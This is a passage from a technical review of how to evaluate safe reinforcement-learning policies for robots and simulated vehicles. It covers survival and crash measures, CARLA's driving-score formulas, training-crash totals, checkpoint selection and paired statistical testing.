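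PPO's results are close to those of running RAREID-PPO in 23% of episodes and leaving the car parked in the rest. That mixture would have a survival probability of 0.85, a return of 1.31 and a mean length of 888 steps. These averages therefore give little reason to think that PPO is better than RAREID-PPO at avoiding obstacles when it pursues a target. The point agent's SAC policy survives less often than the car's PPO policy but crashes half as often per target, though some of that difference may come from the point agent being easier to steer.

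The decimals make the equality in crashes per target between the two car policies look much more certain than it is. Within Scherer's tolerances of 0.1 in survival probability and 1 point in return, PPO could have 0.1 to 1.4 crashes per target, and RAREID-PPO 0.3 to 0.6. The difference in crashes per step is much more certain, because RAREID-PPO crashes more than three times as often per step as PPO even at the least favorable ends of the tolerances. All these figures come from one training run per algorithm.

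The right exposure depends on what the operator will hold fixed. If the car must run for a fixed time, crashes per step are relevant, and PPO has about an eighth as many as RAREID-PPO. If it must reach 100 targets, both policies would crash about 45 times at these rates, but PPO would need about 277,000 steps and RAREID-PPO about 37,000. Crashes per target suit a delivery robot, for example, because its owner has a fixed number of deliveries to make and gains nothing from time the robot spends parked. But this rate is undefined for a policy that reaches no targets and very imprecise for one that reaches few.

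Scherer also doubts that PPO learned to drive safely here, attributing its high survival to a probable lack of action. Scherer warns that policies can maximize survival probability and episode length by staying passive, and suggests watching recorded episodes, since a policy might collect one early reward and then refuse any further risk. Recordings would also help in judging RAREID-PPO. Scherer takes its return of more than 5 as a sign that it consistently reaches one target, but an average of 1.44 could equally come from a few episodes with many targets and many with none.

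### Low cost without progress

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) describe a more extreme case in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*. They tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description, could help a policy avoid collisions. Part of the study used level 2 of Safety-Gymnasium's FormulaOne task, in which a race car has 1,000 steps to follow a walled track with 200 barriers and seven stages. In 1,000 test episodes from 20 training runs, the car never completed a stage.

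Lower cost on this track mostly meant less driving. Tetteh and Fleming compared the averages of six groups of runs, each with a different algorithm or setting. Mean cost correlated strongly with both distance driven (0.978) and net progress (0.991), but two of the six groups account for much of that correlation. The other four drove similar distances, from 1.91 to 2.31 units, and their mean costs still differed by a factor of 2.5. So distance does not explain every difference in cost, but ranking policies by cost still would not show which ones can drive the track.

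The returns in the training logs were misleading too, because they included a bonus at every step for camera images that matched descriptions of good driving. Two versions of the CPO algorithm logged returns of 21.6 and 63.9 at similar costs, but without the bonus their returns differed by less than 0.1. Another group logged 31.8 late in training but scored 0.06 in tests that counted only the task's own reward. Evaluators should therefore report return without bonuses, along with a direct measure of progress such as stages completed.

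A policy can also be inactive in only some of its episodes. On the hardest of the study's MetaDrive driving tasks, 28.6% of episodes with the CLIP method had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Reporting the share of such episodes is an easy way to detect a policy that is sometimes inactive.

### Measures that combine success and safety

One remedy is to report the share of episodes in which the policy completes the task safely, which Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) call the safe success rate in *RT-SAFE*. They tested eight vision-language models as controllers for a robot in a simulated city. An episode counts if the robot reaches its destination with no collision, no contact with a hazard such as spilled oil, and no traffic violation. The robot reached its destination in 94.4% of episodes but did so safely in only 0.7%.

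A parked robot has a safe success rate of zero, so inaction no longer scores well. The robot would also be unsafe in this benchmark, because pedestrians and vehicles keep moving while the model decides what to do. At the hardest level, about 84% of collisions happened while the model was deciding.

Safe success stops being informative when almost every episode fails. A rate of 0.7% is about 6 of the 864 episodes, too few to rank eight models. When Xu and colleagues let the models reason for longer at the hardest level, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per episode, but safe success could fall only from 0.7% to zero. Collisions per episode can still differ between policies at that point, as can collisions per 100 meters of progress, which Xu and colleagues report for the policies they trained themselves.

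Safe success also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Two policies that succeed safely in 60% of episodes get the same score, even if one times out in the rest and the other crashes. The crash probability therefore has to appear next to the safe success score.

Girstl and colleagues use a related measure for training. Their safe goal count is the number of training episodes that reach the goal with a cost within budget, and their safe goal rate is the share of episodes that do so. They argue that separate averages for reward and cost leave it unclear whether a little more cost is acceptable for more reward. The combined measure still requires that decision, because any successful episode within the budget counts fully and any episode over it counts for nothing, however small the excess. Their budget was 5, so an episode with five steps in forbidden cells still counted as safe.

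The count also favors faster policies, because shorter trips fit more episodes into the same number of steps. In 500,000 steps, a policy that takes 50 steps per trip and succeeds safely in 60% of trips reaches 6,000 safe goals, while one that takes 100 steps and succeeds safely in 95% reaches 4,750. The second policy has the higher safe goal rate, and if all the other trips are unsafe, it has 250 unsafe trips compared with 4,000 for the first.

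In the two-room maze, the rate revealed policies that were too sensitive to cost and got stuck in corners. Only Girstl and colleagues' own method exceeded 60%. But they tuned that method for the study and ran most of the competing methods with default settings, so the gap may overstate its advantage.

Measuring survival and success separately can show more than combining them. Li and colleagues report survival time alongside time at goal, the number of steps the robot spends in the target area. In their car task, the method that raised average survival from 465 to 556 steps raised time at goal only from 2.2 to 2.4. Both time-at-goal figures are small because the target moves once the car reaches it. Per 1,000 steps survived, time at goal fell from 4.7 to 4.3, so the car lasted longer without reaching targets any faster. On a course with pitfalls, a four-legged robot improved on both measures,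 with survival rising from 381 to 788 steps and time at goal from 99 to 313.

Time at goal can also hide failures. It rose in all twelve tasks that Li and colleagues tested, but the share of episodes that reached the goal fell in five of them. In those five, the robots that reached the goal stayed there long enough to raise the average.

Another option is to plot return against crash probability, with one point for each trained policy. One policy beats another if it has both a higher return and a lower crash probability, but no policy that ever crashes can beat the parked policy this way. The straight line from the parked policy to the most active one is a useful reference, because it shows what an operator could achieve by running the active policy in some episodes and parking in the rest. In the invented example, running the fast policy in one episode out of five gives a crash probability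 of 0.1 and 2.4 targets per episode. The careful policy gets 8 targets at the same crash probability, so it improves on that mix. Scherer's PPO car, however, lies almost exactly on the line between the parked car and RAREID-PPO.

If the return includes survival bonuses or crash penalties, safety affects both axes of a plot of safety against return. Targets reached or distance covered would then be a better choice for the return axis. Readers still have to decide between a policy with more reward and one with fewer crashes.

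### The CARLA driving score

CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard, shows how a combined score can reward stopping. Its driving score for a route is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction penalty between 0 and 1. In the older version described in *LangProp* (2024), each infraction multiplied the penalty by a fixed factor, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. The factors compound, so on a long route each new infraction can lower the score by more than the extra distance raises it.

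According to CARLA, participants found that the best way to get a high score was to end the simulation partway through the route. In March 2025, the organizers introduced version 2.1, which divides the completion percentage by 1 plus a weighted count of infractions. The weights in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* include 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. The table compares the two formulas for a car that hits another vehicle once in each fifth of the route.

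| Route completed | Collisions | Older score | Version 2.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 2 | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 3 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 5 | 7.8 | 22.2 |

With the older formula, this car would nearly double its score by stopping at 40%. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes the same effect on long routes and uses a normalized score there to avoid it. The incentive mattered in practice because infractions were frequent. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the best score on version 2.0 was 6.8 out of 100.

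The new formula always rewards further driving if infractions come at a steady rate, but it can still reward stopping if the danger lies ahead. A car with no infractions at 80% of the route scores 80, and finishing with one vehicle collision would lower its score to 59. Stopping may be the right decision, since a car that cannot handle the next junction should not enter it, but a high score then no longer means that the car can drive the route.

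A single score also hides the type of failure. In CARLA, a car that completes half the route without an infraction scores 50, and so does one that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian. To tell the two cars apart, a reader needs the route completion, the infraction penalty and the number of each type of infraction per kilometer, which CARLA also reports.

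## What crash totals in training say about the finished policy

Cumulative crashes count the failures that occur while a policy is being trained, whereas survival probability and driving scores measure how it performs in a test. In a simulator, a crash requires only a reset, but on real hardware it can damage the robot, take time to repair and may injure people. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of environments for research on safe learning, gives the example of a factory robot arm that starts training by flailing at random and could hit people working nearby.

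The total number of crashes during training is a poor guide to the finished policy's safety, because it includes the crashes of every earlier version of the policy.

### Equal totals, different policies

Two hypothetical training runs each last a million steps and have 1,000 crashes. The "front-loaded" run crashes often at first and then not at all, while the "steady" run crashes at the same rate throughout.

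| Training steps so far | Crashes, front-loaded run | Crashes, steady run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 800 | 100 |
| 200,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 500,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 800,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The slope of each curve gives the current crash rate. Over the last 200,000 steps, the steady run added 200 crashes, or 1 per 1,000 steps. At that rate, its policy has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, if the crash risk is the same at every step. The front-loaded run added no crashes, so with 95% confidence its rate is below about 3/200,000, or 0.015 per 1,000 steps, and its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is at least 98.5%. Both estimates assume that the policy changed little over those 200,000 steps.

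Lengthening that window makes the estimated crash rate more precise but includes more crashes by older policies. The random error in a crash count is roughly its square root, so 200 crashes give the rate to within about 7%, while a window of 10,000 steps would contain about 10 crashes and give it to within about 32%. In the training log of the simulated car described at the start, the last 50,000 steps had 24 crashes, or 0.48 per 1,000 steps. That is close to the 0.51 from the car's ten test episodes, while the average over the whole log was 2.54.

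Some papers plot the average crash or violation rate since the start of training, which is easy to mistake for the current rate. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a rolling rate for early training and this cumulative average for the whole run. Its method has fewer violations early on, and the cumulative curves later move closer together. The later differences were therefore smaller, but the cumulative curves alone don't show which method was safer at the end. Suppose one method has 200 fewer crashes than another in the first 100,000 steps and then 0.1 more per 1,000 steps. After a million steps, it still has 110 fewer crashes in total, even though it crashed more often for the last 90% of the run.

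### What else changes the total

Even the slope measures the policy under training conditions, which include exploration. Suppose 1% of a car's actions in training are random and 5% of those cause a crash. Exploration alone then causes an average of 0.5 crashes per 1,000 steps, but the car might have none in a test without random actions.

Starting states also affect crash totals. A robot that starts half its training episodes next to a wall will probably crash more often than one that always starts in open space, even if their finished policies are equally good.

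The total also depends on whether the experimenter stops each run after the same number of steps or the same number of episodes. For example, two policies might be trained in episodes that end at a crash or after 500 steps. Policy X crashes in half its episodes, always at step 490, and policy Y crashes in 40% of its episodes, always at step 10.

| Policy | Mean episode length | Crashes in 1,000 episodes | Crashes in 300,000 steps |
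|---|---|---|---|
| X | 495 | 500 | 303 |
| Y | 304 | 400 | 395 |

Y has fewer crashes per episode and X has fewer per step. Matching training runs by episodes would also give X about 63% more experience to learn from. Matching by steps is usually fairer because steps measure how much experience the learner has had.

Finally, a paper should state which episodes it counts. In Scherer's million-step runs, RARE paused 20 times to test the policy, running at least 10 episodes from each of up to 25 archived situations. With a full archive, that makes at least 5,000 test episodes, compared with 2,000 training episodes if none ends in a crash. On a real robot, crashes in those tests would be as expensive as those in training.

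### From cost rate to time to safety

Early papers on safe exploration had no agreed measure. According to Ray and colleagues, some compared cost curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted violations. Ray and colleagues argued for a measure that covers everything the agent does in training, and proposed the cost rate:

cost rate = total cost in training / total training steps.

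If each crash costs 1 and ends the episode, the cost rate is the number of crashes per step over the whole of training. Multiplying the cost rate by the mean episode length gives the average cost of a training episode. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means the average cost of a training episode was within the limit.

Dividing by steps makes runs of different lengths easier to compare, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can "average away" a bad start. If the front-loaded run continued to 10 million steps without another crash, its cost rate would fall from 1 to 0.1 per 1,000 steps, even though the same 1,000 crashes had happened. They also note that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a stable one. The front-loaded and steady runs have equal cost rates as well as equal totals, so dividing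 by steps does not distinguish them.

Ray and colleagues rank any agent whose final policy violates the constraint below any agent whose final policy meets it. They use return and the cost rate over training only to compare agents that meet the constraint. Their results show that algorithms can rank differently on safety during training and safety of the final policy. Averaged over 18 tasks and scaled so that plain PPO scores 1, PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian (0.245 against 0.265), but its final policies exceeded the limit by more (0.026 against 0.018). With three seeds per task, differences this small may be due to chance.

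In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) aimed mainly to reduce cumulative failures. Their method trains a second network, the safety critic, to overestimate the probability that an action leads to failure. Before each step, the robot draws an action from its policy and checks the critic's estimate. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. A failure ends the episode.

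Under one theorem, total failures grow no faster than the square root of the number of training steps, provided the permitted failure probability at step t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. If failures follow square-root growth, four times as much training produces twice as many failures, and the current failure rate is half the average so far. A run with 1,000 failures in its first million steps would then be failing 0.5 times per 1,000 steps, falling to 0.25 times after 4 million steps. The rate approaches zero without reaching it, so the theorem does not show that the policy at any particular point in training is free of failures. The bound also grows with the number of states and actions, which is infinite for a robot with continuous controls. In the accompanying experiments, some failures occurred even with the permitted probability set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate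 early in training.

Those experiments are good evidence that cumulative failures don't measure final safety. Two of the competing methods also reached almost zero failures per episode, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method did so much earlier. Its advantage in total failures therefore came largely from early training, and the finished policies may have been about equally safe.

It is also a mistake to infer safe training from a safe final policy. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the return and cost of the final policy, neither of which includes violations earlier in training. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark with ten seeds per method, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the cost budget while training a simulated humanoid to run under a speed limit, but all of them met it at the end. The benchmark counts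 only violations of the budget, so a run that stays just below it throughout scores zero. Ray and colleagues had argued against such measures because costs below the limit are also a risk.

Other recent measures describe how training violations are spread over time. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, divide training into epochs, each a batch of episodes, and call an epoch unsafe if its average cost is above the limit. They report three measures:

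- Violation frequency is the share of unsafe epochs after the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until average cost is back within the limit.
- Reward preservation is how much of its return the policy keeps during the recovery.

Violation frequency separates the two runs with equal totals. The front-loaded run has a frequency of zero because all its crashes came in the first 20% of training. If the limit is 0.1 crashes per 1,000-step episode, the steady run is unsafe in almost every epoch. But this measure leaves out the front-loaded run's 1,000 crashes, so it cannot replace the total when crashes are expensive. Zhang and colleagues define their violation rate differently, computing it from all training episodes, including the earliest, so the reductions they report indicate safer training but not necessarily a safer final policy.

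Time to safety needs to be read together with violation frequency. A method with 20 violations of one epoch each has a mean time to safety of 1, while a method with a single ten-epoch violation has a mean of 10, even though it spends half as many epochs over the limit. The steady run never recovers, so it has no time to safety. Leaving out such violations would make the worst runs look better, so an evaluator needs a rule for violations still ongoing when training ends.

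Belouadah and colleagues tested their method on three simulated walking and running robots. It took 2.3 to 4.2 epochs to recover where small changes to the policy had little effect on cost, and 5.3 to 7.5 epochs where such changes had a large effect. The researchers attribute the slower recoveries to deliberately cautious updates. The policies kept about 99% or more of their return in both cases. The recovery times describe the learning process, not how quickly a robot drives out of a hazard zone.

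*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) requires safety in every training episode and tests its method on a real remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a target behind three tires without hitting them. It started with a cautious policy trained in a simulator. At each step, the method adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost to come, and switches to the cautious policy if the sum reaches the budget. In all five repetitions, the car stayed within the constraint throughout learning, and its return roughly doubled.

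In their simulated experiments, Wendl and colleagues report the largest cost recorded during training. Unlike a cost rate, this maximum cannot fall as training continues. It suits a requirement that must always hold, but it does not show how often the policy came close to the limit. The guarantee also depends on having a safe initial policy. Any simulator crashes that occurred while producing that cautious policy are not included in the crash total on hardware.

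### Where training and testing disagree in Scherer's Circle task

In several of Scherer's Circle results, which use five seeds per algorithm, training crashes were misleading about test results. The table compares the RARE versions with the standard algorithm they extend. The shaped reward is the one with a crash penalty.

| Robot, level and reward | Comparison | Crashes in training | Survival in testing |
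|---|---|---|---|
| Point, level 2, original | RAREID-PPO with PPO | Fewer | Lower |
| Car, level 1, original | RAREID-SAC and RAREPR-SAC with SAC | About the same | Higher |
| Car, level 2, shaped | RAREID-PPO with PPO | Many more | Slightly higher |
| Car, level 1, shaped | RAREPR-SAC with SAC | Slightly more | Higher |

Training and testing results agreed in other cases. For both robots, with the shaped reward at level 1, plain PPO crashed less than RAREID-PPO in training and survived more often in testing. So the training total gives some indication of how safe the finished policy is, but it is unreliable.

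One reason is that RARE's training and test episodes start in different places. Another is that Scherer tested the checkpoint with the highest training reward, which could come from any part of the run, so the final total may include crashes that happened after it. The slope of the crash curve around the chosen checkpoint would be a better comparison.

Chance may also explain part of the disagreement. The point agent's RAREID-PPO policies varied much more in testing than its PPO policies, and Scherer suspects that a single bad seed lowered their average. If one of five policies always crashes, it can lower average survival by up to 0.2. If that policy went wrong only late in training, it would affect the average crash total much less.

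### Why risky restarts often did not raise the total

Scherer expected the restarts to make RARE crash more in training. The method also gives more weight to archived situations as the policy gets better from the normal start, so a fairly competent policy keeps returning to places where it could still improve. But in several comparisons, RARE crashed no more often than the standard algorithm. Under the original reward at level 2 of the Circle task, RAREID-PPO crashed less than PPO with both robots.

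Scherer's explanation is that, in a simple environment, the policy quickly learns to handle critical situations and then avoids crashes that the standard algorithm still has. Suppose plain PPO has 4 crashes per 1,000 steps for the first 100,000 steps and 0.5 per 1,000 after that, while RAREID-PPO has 6 and then 0.25. RAREID-PPO would have 200 more crashes than plain PPO after 100,000 steps, the same number after 900,000, and 25 fewer after a million (825 against 850).

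In the five-million-step Circle runs with the shaped reward, RAREID-PPO crashed more than PPO with both robots at both levels. If the explanation above were complete, the longer training should have favored RARE. A plausible reason it didn't is that plain PPO had already learned from the crash penalty to avoid the walls, so RARE's restarts helped less but still had their drawbacks. The shaped runs differed in both reward and length, so these results don't separate the two effects.

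The way RAREID chooses its starting situations may also limit the damage. It favors those with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best and current results. If every policy so far has crashed from a situation, the gap is small, so RAREID gives that situation low priority after first evaluating it. Its restarts are therefore less dangerous than they would be if it chose them by crash risk alone.

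### Whether training crashes should count

Ray and colleagues treat training crashes as part of safety because they expect more learning to take place in the real world, as simulators cannot reproduce complex systems or human behavior well enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes the same position and says it is unacceptable for a robot to learn quickly by crashing repeatedly.

Other studies evaluate only the finished policy. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, bases its main results on one selected checkpoint per seed, each tested for 1,000 episodes. Scherer wants few training crashes on real machines, to save time and repair costs, but considers the safety of the trained policy "even more essential" because failures in use can be catastrophic.

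The disagreement is mostly about where training takes place. Scherer's implementation of RARE needs a simulator that can restore saved states, so crashes in training do no physical harm, and it makes sense to judge the method by the finished policy. Scherer suggests replacing state restoration with a policy that drives the robot back to archived situations. If that made it possible to train on a real robot, the safety assessment would have to count training crashes. It also has to count them for a robot that keeps learning while in use, because every policy the robot tries is deployed.

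When crashes in training and use are equally harmful, an operator can add them together. Suppose one method causes 500 more crashes in training than another but lowers the crash probability per trip from 0.05 to 0.04. It prevents one crash per 100 trips, so it needs 50,000 trips to offset the extra training crashes. At ten trips a day per robot, that would take a single robot almost 14 years and a fleet of 1,000 robots five days.

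## Comparing algorithms fairly

The ranking of two algorithms can depend on how the experimenter trained, selected and tested their policies, even if the crash counts are correct.

### Number of training seeds

With one seed per algorithm, as in Scherer's Goal task, a difference due to luck can easily look like a difference between algorithms. Survival probability had a standard deviation of 0.22 across the car's PPO policies at level 1 of the Circle task. If it varied as much in the Goal task, two PPO runs that differed only in their seed would have survival probabilities more than 0.2 apart about half the time.

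In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed significantly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues showed that some conclusions from popular benchmarks changed once the analysis accounted for the uncertainty from having only a few runs. They recommended reporting interval estimates and the whole distribution of scores.

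Practice is still uneven. The 2026 benchmark CRAX uses ten seeds per method, while Tetteh and Fleming's study of high-cost episodes, from the same year, has between one and four runs behind each result. Even ten is few if seeds vary a lot. For two algorithms with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.06, the number of seeds needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.1 at the 5% significance level is roughly

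7.85 × (0.22² + 0.06²) / 0.1² = 41 per algorithm.

With five seeds each, the gap would have to be about 0.3.

### Which checkpoint is tested

In the invented example below, the selection rule decides which method looks safer.

| Training steps | Return, method A | Survival, method A | Return, method B | Survival, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 15.8 | 0.90 | 14.9 | 0.70 |
| 800,000 | 16.3 | 0.62 | 15.2 | 0.74 |
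| 1,000,000 | 16.0 | 0.84 | 15.6 | 0.78 |

B looks safer (0.78 against 0.62) if the experimenter tests the checkpoint with the highest return, but A looks safer (0.84 against 0.78) if the experimenter tests the last checkpoint.

Scherer's rule of testing the checkpoint with the highest training reward does not treat the algorithms equally, because only RARE earns part of that reward after restarting from archived situations. A RARE checkpoint may therefore be selected because its restarts happened to be easy. It would be fairer to run a few episodes from the normal start at every checkpoint and select on those results.

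Performance can differ more between checkpoints than between algorithms. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had a robot fold towels using two checkpoints from the same training run. The earlier one succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92%.

Selecting the checkpoint with the best test result creates another error. Suppose every checkpoint has a true survival probability of 0.7 and the experimenter tests each for 100 episodes. The best result will average about 0.78 with 20 checkpoints and 0.81 with 100, just by luck. Selecting on one set of episodes and reporting results from a new set avoids this error. Scherer's survival estimates avoid it because they come from episodes that were not used for selection.

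### Dropped runs

Gros and colleagues trained several policies per algorithm but averaged only over those that reached the goal at all. If none did, they reported that training had failed. Suppose method A reaches the goal with probability 0.9 in four of ten training runs and never in the other six, while method B reaches it with probability 0.74 in all ten. B averages 0.74 either way, but A averages 0.9 over its successful runs and 0.36 over all ten.

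The rule favors whichever algorithm fails more often. That algorithm may not have been RARE, since two of the competing methods never found the goal in one of the benchmarks. But Gros and colleagues do not report how many runs they dropped, so readers cannot correct for the effect.

Dropping failed runs always raises the average goal-reaching probability, because each one counts as zero, but it can raise or lower the average survival probability, because a failed policy may crash every time or never move. It is best to report the share of runs that failed and an average that includes them. Scherer kept a suspected bad seed in the point agent's RAREID-PPO results, although this made RARE look worse.

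### Random actions and test conditions

In a test, a PPO or SAC policy can either draw actions at random from its learned distribution or always take the most likely action. Suppose a car passes obstacles with an average clearance of 20 cm, and random steering shifts its path with a standard deviation of 10 cm. It hits an obstacle on 2.3% of passes, so it survives ten passes with probability 0.79. Without the randomness, it would survive all ten. Testing one algorithm with random actions and another without them could create a gap of 0.21 in survival probability even if both had learned the same policy.

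Removing randomness does not always help, because a robot that always takes the most likely action can get stuck against an object when a random movement would have freed it. Every algorithm should be tested with the same setting, random or not, that the real machine will use. Scherer's policies chose random actions in RARE's evaluation stages, and the final tests probably did the same because they used the same code.

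Starting conditions can matter even more. Snyder and colleagues tested a single policy that cleans up spills with a robot arm. It succeeded in 80% of trials with a towel and mug like those in its training data, but in only 28% with a different towel and mug. If one algorithm had been tested with the first set of objects and another with the second, the gap of 52 percentage points would have looked like a difference in skill.

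### Tuning and access to the safety cost

Scherer used the default settings of a standard software library for PPO and SAC, with and without RARE. This treats the algorithms equally, but the defaults may suit some better than others, and Scherer notes that tuning could change the results. Tuning only one's own method is less fair. If survival probability varies across plausible settings with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 settings will have a survival probability about 0.19 higher than a typical one. The improvement is real, but a competing method might have gained as much from the same effort. Each algorithm should get the same number of tuning runs, on seeds and layouts that the final test does not use.

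In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reduced such differences by implementing four existing safe-learning methods and a new one of their own in the same training program. All five received the same cost signal, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the same cost threshold in all six tasks. A shared threshold can still suit some methods better than others.

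They also plotted TD3, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, but labeled it a reference. The label is appropriate because an algorithm that receives a cost signal has information that plain TD3 or PPO lacks. If that algorithm has fewer crashes, the signal may be the reason, and any other method given the same signal might do as well. Standard PPO with a crash penalty would be a better comparison.

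With Scherer's original reward, the standard algorithms and their RARE versions received no information about the cost, except that a violation ended the episode. Comparing them is therefore fair in this respect, but comparing RARE with a constrained method such as CPO, which uses the cost in training, would not be. In the Circle task, RARE's advantage was generally smaller when the reward included a crash penalty, but the runs with the penalty were also longer.

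### Whether a smaller spread is safer

For the car at level 1 of the Circle task, under the original reward, PPO had slightly better averages than RAREID-PPO on all three test measures, but its survival probability varied much more between seeds (standard deviation 0.22 versus 0.06). Scherer counts RAREID-PPO's smaller spread as a safety improvement.

Whether it is one depends on how many policies the developer trains and whether the developer can test them before use. The two invented algorithms below have the same standard deviations as Scherer's.

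| | Survival probability of five policies | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | 0.99, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Consistent | 0.90, 0.87, 0.83, 0.79, 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

A developer who can train five policies, test them thoroughly and deploy the best should choose the variable algorithm, because its best policy crashes in 1% of episodes, compared with 10% for the consistent algorithm. If the developer can train only one policy and do little testing, they may prefer the consistent algorithm, because the variable one has a one-in-five chance of producing a policy that crashes in more than half of episodes.

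If a manufacturer trains a separate policy for every robot and sells the robots untested, the mean determines the total number of crashes, so the variable algorithm is slightly better. But the customers who received a bad policy would have most of those crashes. A larger spread can also raise the chance of a long run of episodes without a crash. The probability that a randomly chosen policy completes ten episodes without a crash is 0.48 for the variable algorithm and 0.18 for the consistent one.

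The evidence that RARE reduces the spread is also mixed. In the eight Circle comparisons between PPO and RAREID-PPO at levels with walls, RAREID-PPO's spread was clearly smaller in four and larger in two. A standard deviation from five seeds is imprecise, since one bad policy can account for most of it.

### When the measures disagree

In the Goal task at level 2 with 5 points per target, the car's PPO policy did best on both safety measures, while RAREID-PPO had the highest return. A researcher who chose the main measure after seeing these results could declare either algorithm the better one. The evaluator should therefore name a primary measure before testing, based on the intended use, and report the other measures as secondary results.

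One policy dominates another if it is better on every measure, in which case the two can be ranked without deciding how much each measure matters. For the point agent on the same task, SAC dominates RAREPR-SAC, with a higher return (5.86 against 5.33), a higher survival probability and longer episodes. Because return is one of the measures, a policy cannot dominate an active one merely by standing still.

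Dominance in the observed averages is weak evidence on its own. If two policies are equally good and the three measures are independent, one policy will lead on all three in a quarter of comparisons. Survival and episode length are closely related, so the true figure is higher. A claim of dominance needs a statistically significant difference on each measure. Each test can use the usual 5% level, because the claim requires all three to be significant.

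Claiming that an algorithm is better on at least one of several measures carries a higher risk of a false positive, because each additional test adds another chance of one. Scherer's experiments at levels with obstacles allow 84 comparisons between a RARE version and its standard algorithm, or 252 across the three test measures. If RARE had no effect, about 13 of these 252 would be significant at the 5% level.

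The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.2, the first is below its threshold of 0.0125 but the second exceeds 0.0167, so only the first result is significant.

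### Testing both policies on the same layouts

When layouts vary in difficulty, two policies should be tested on the same ones. Suppose an evaluator runs policies A and B once on each of 200 layouts. Both survive on 120 and both crash on 50. Only A survives on 22, and only B survives on 8. A's survival probability is 0.71 and B's is 0.64. A standard test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the difference could easily be chance.

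McNemar's test uses only the 30 layouts where the two policies' results differ. If the policies were equally safe, each of these layouts would be as likely to favor A as B. A split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would then occur with probability 0.016, so the same episodes now provide fairly strong evidence that A is safer.

Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, give a formula for the benefit of pairing. They developed it to compare robots on randomly arranged shelves. The variance of the estimated gap between two policies is

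2 × [(1 − p) × σ² + B/J] / K.

Here K is the number of layouts per policy, J is the number of runs on each layout and p is the share of layouts that both policies face. The variance in success rate between layouts is σ², and the variance between runs on the same layout is B. If both policies face all the same layouts, p is 1 and σ² drops out.

The next table gives the number of layouts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 at the 5% significance level, with σ² = 0.15 and B = 0.056.

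| Design | Layouts per policy | Runs per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Different layouts, one run on each | 324 | 324 |
| Different layouts, five runs on each | 254 | 1,270 |
| Same layouts, one run on each | 88 | 88 |

The formula assumes that a hard layout is equally hard for both policies, so the savings are smaller if the policies have trouble with different layouts. Gläßer and colleagues also warn that developers may adapt their robots to a shared set of layouts if they know it in advance. In a simulator, the evaluator can avoid this by generating new layouts after training and using them for both policies.

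In Scherer's modified simulator, the random seed reproduces a layout but does not control the policy's random actions, so runs with the same seed can still differ. Researchers can also train two algorithms on the same seeds, a design that *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes for economic simulations. This reduces the variance of the comparison only if seeds that give one algorithm good results tend to do the same for the other. The benefit may be small in reinforcement learning, where two algorithms soon take different actions and so gather different experience.

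Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2026) give a careful example of paired testing on real robots in *When One Step Is Enough*. They tested whether models that generate each movement by refining random noise over several steps could use a single step instead. In each pair of trials, the objects started in the same positions and the model received the same random noise. The experimenter did not know which version was running. The researchers compared the versions using McNemar's test, with Holm's correction across the four tasks for each model.

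The model FLOWER opened a drawer significantly more often with one step (97% against 81%) but closed an oven significantly less often (75% against 92%). Its success rates over all four tasks, 63.2% and 59.8%, did not differ significantly, so the overall comparison hid two large effects in opposite directions.

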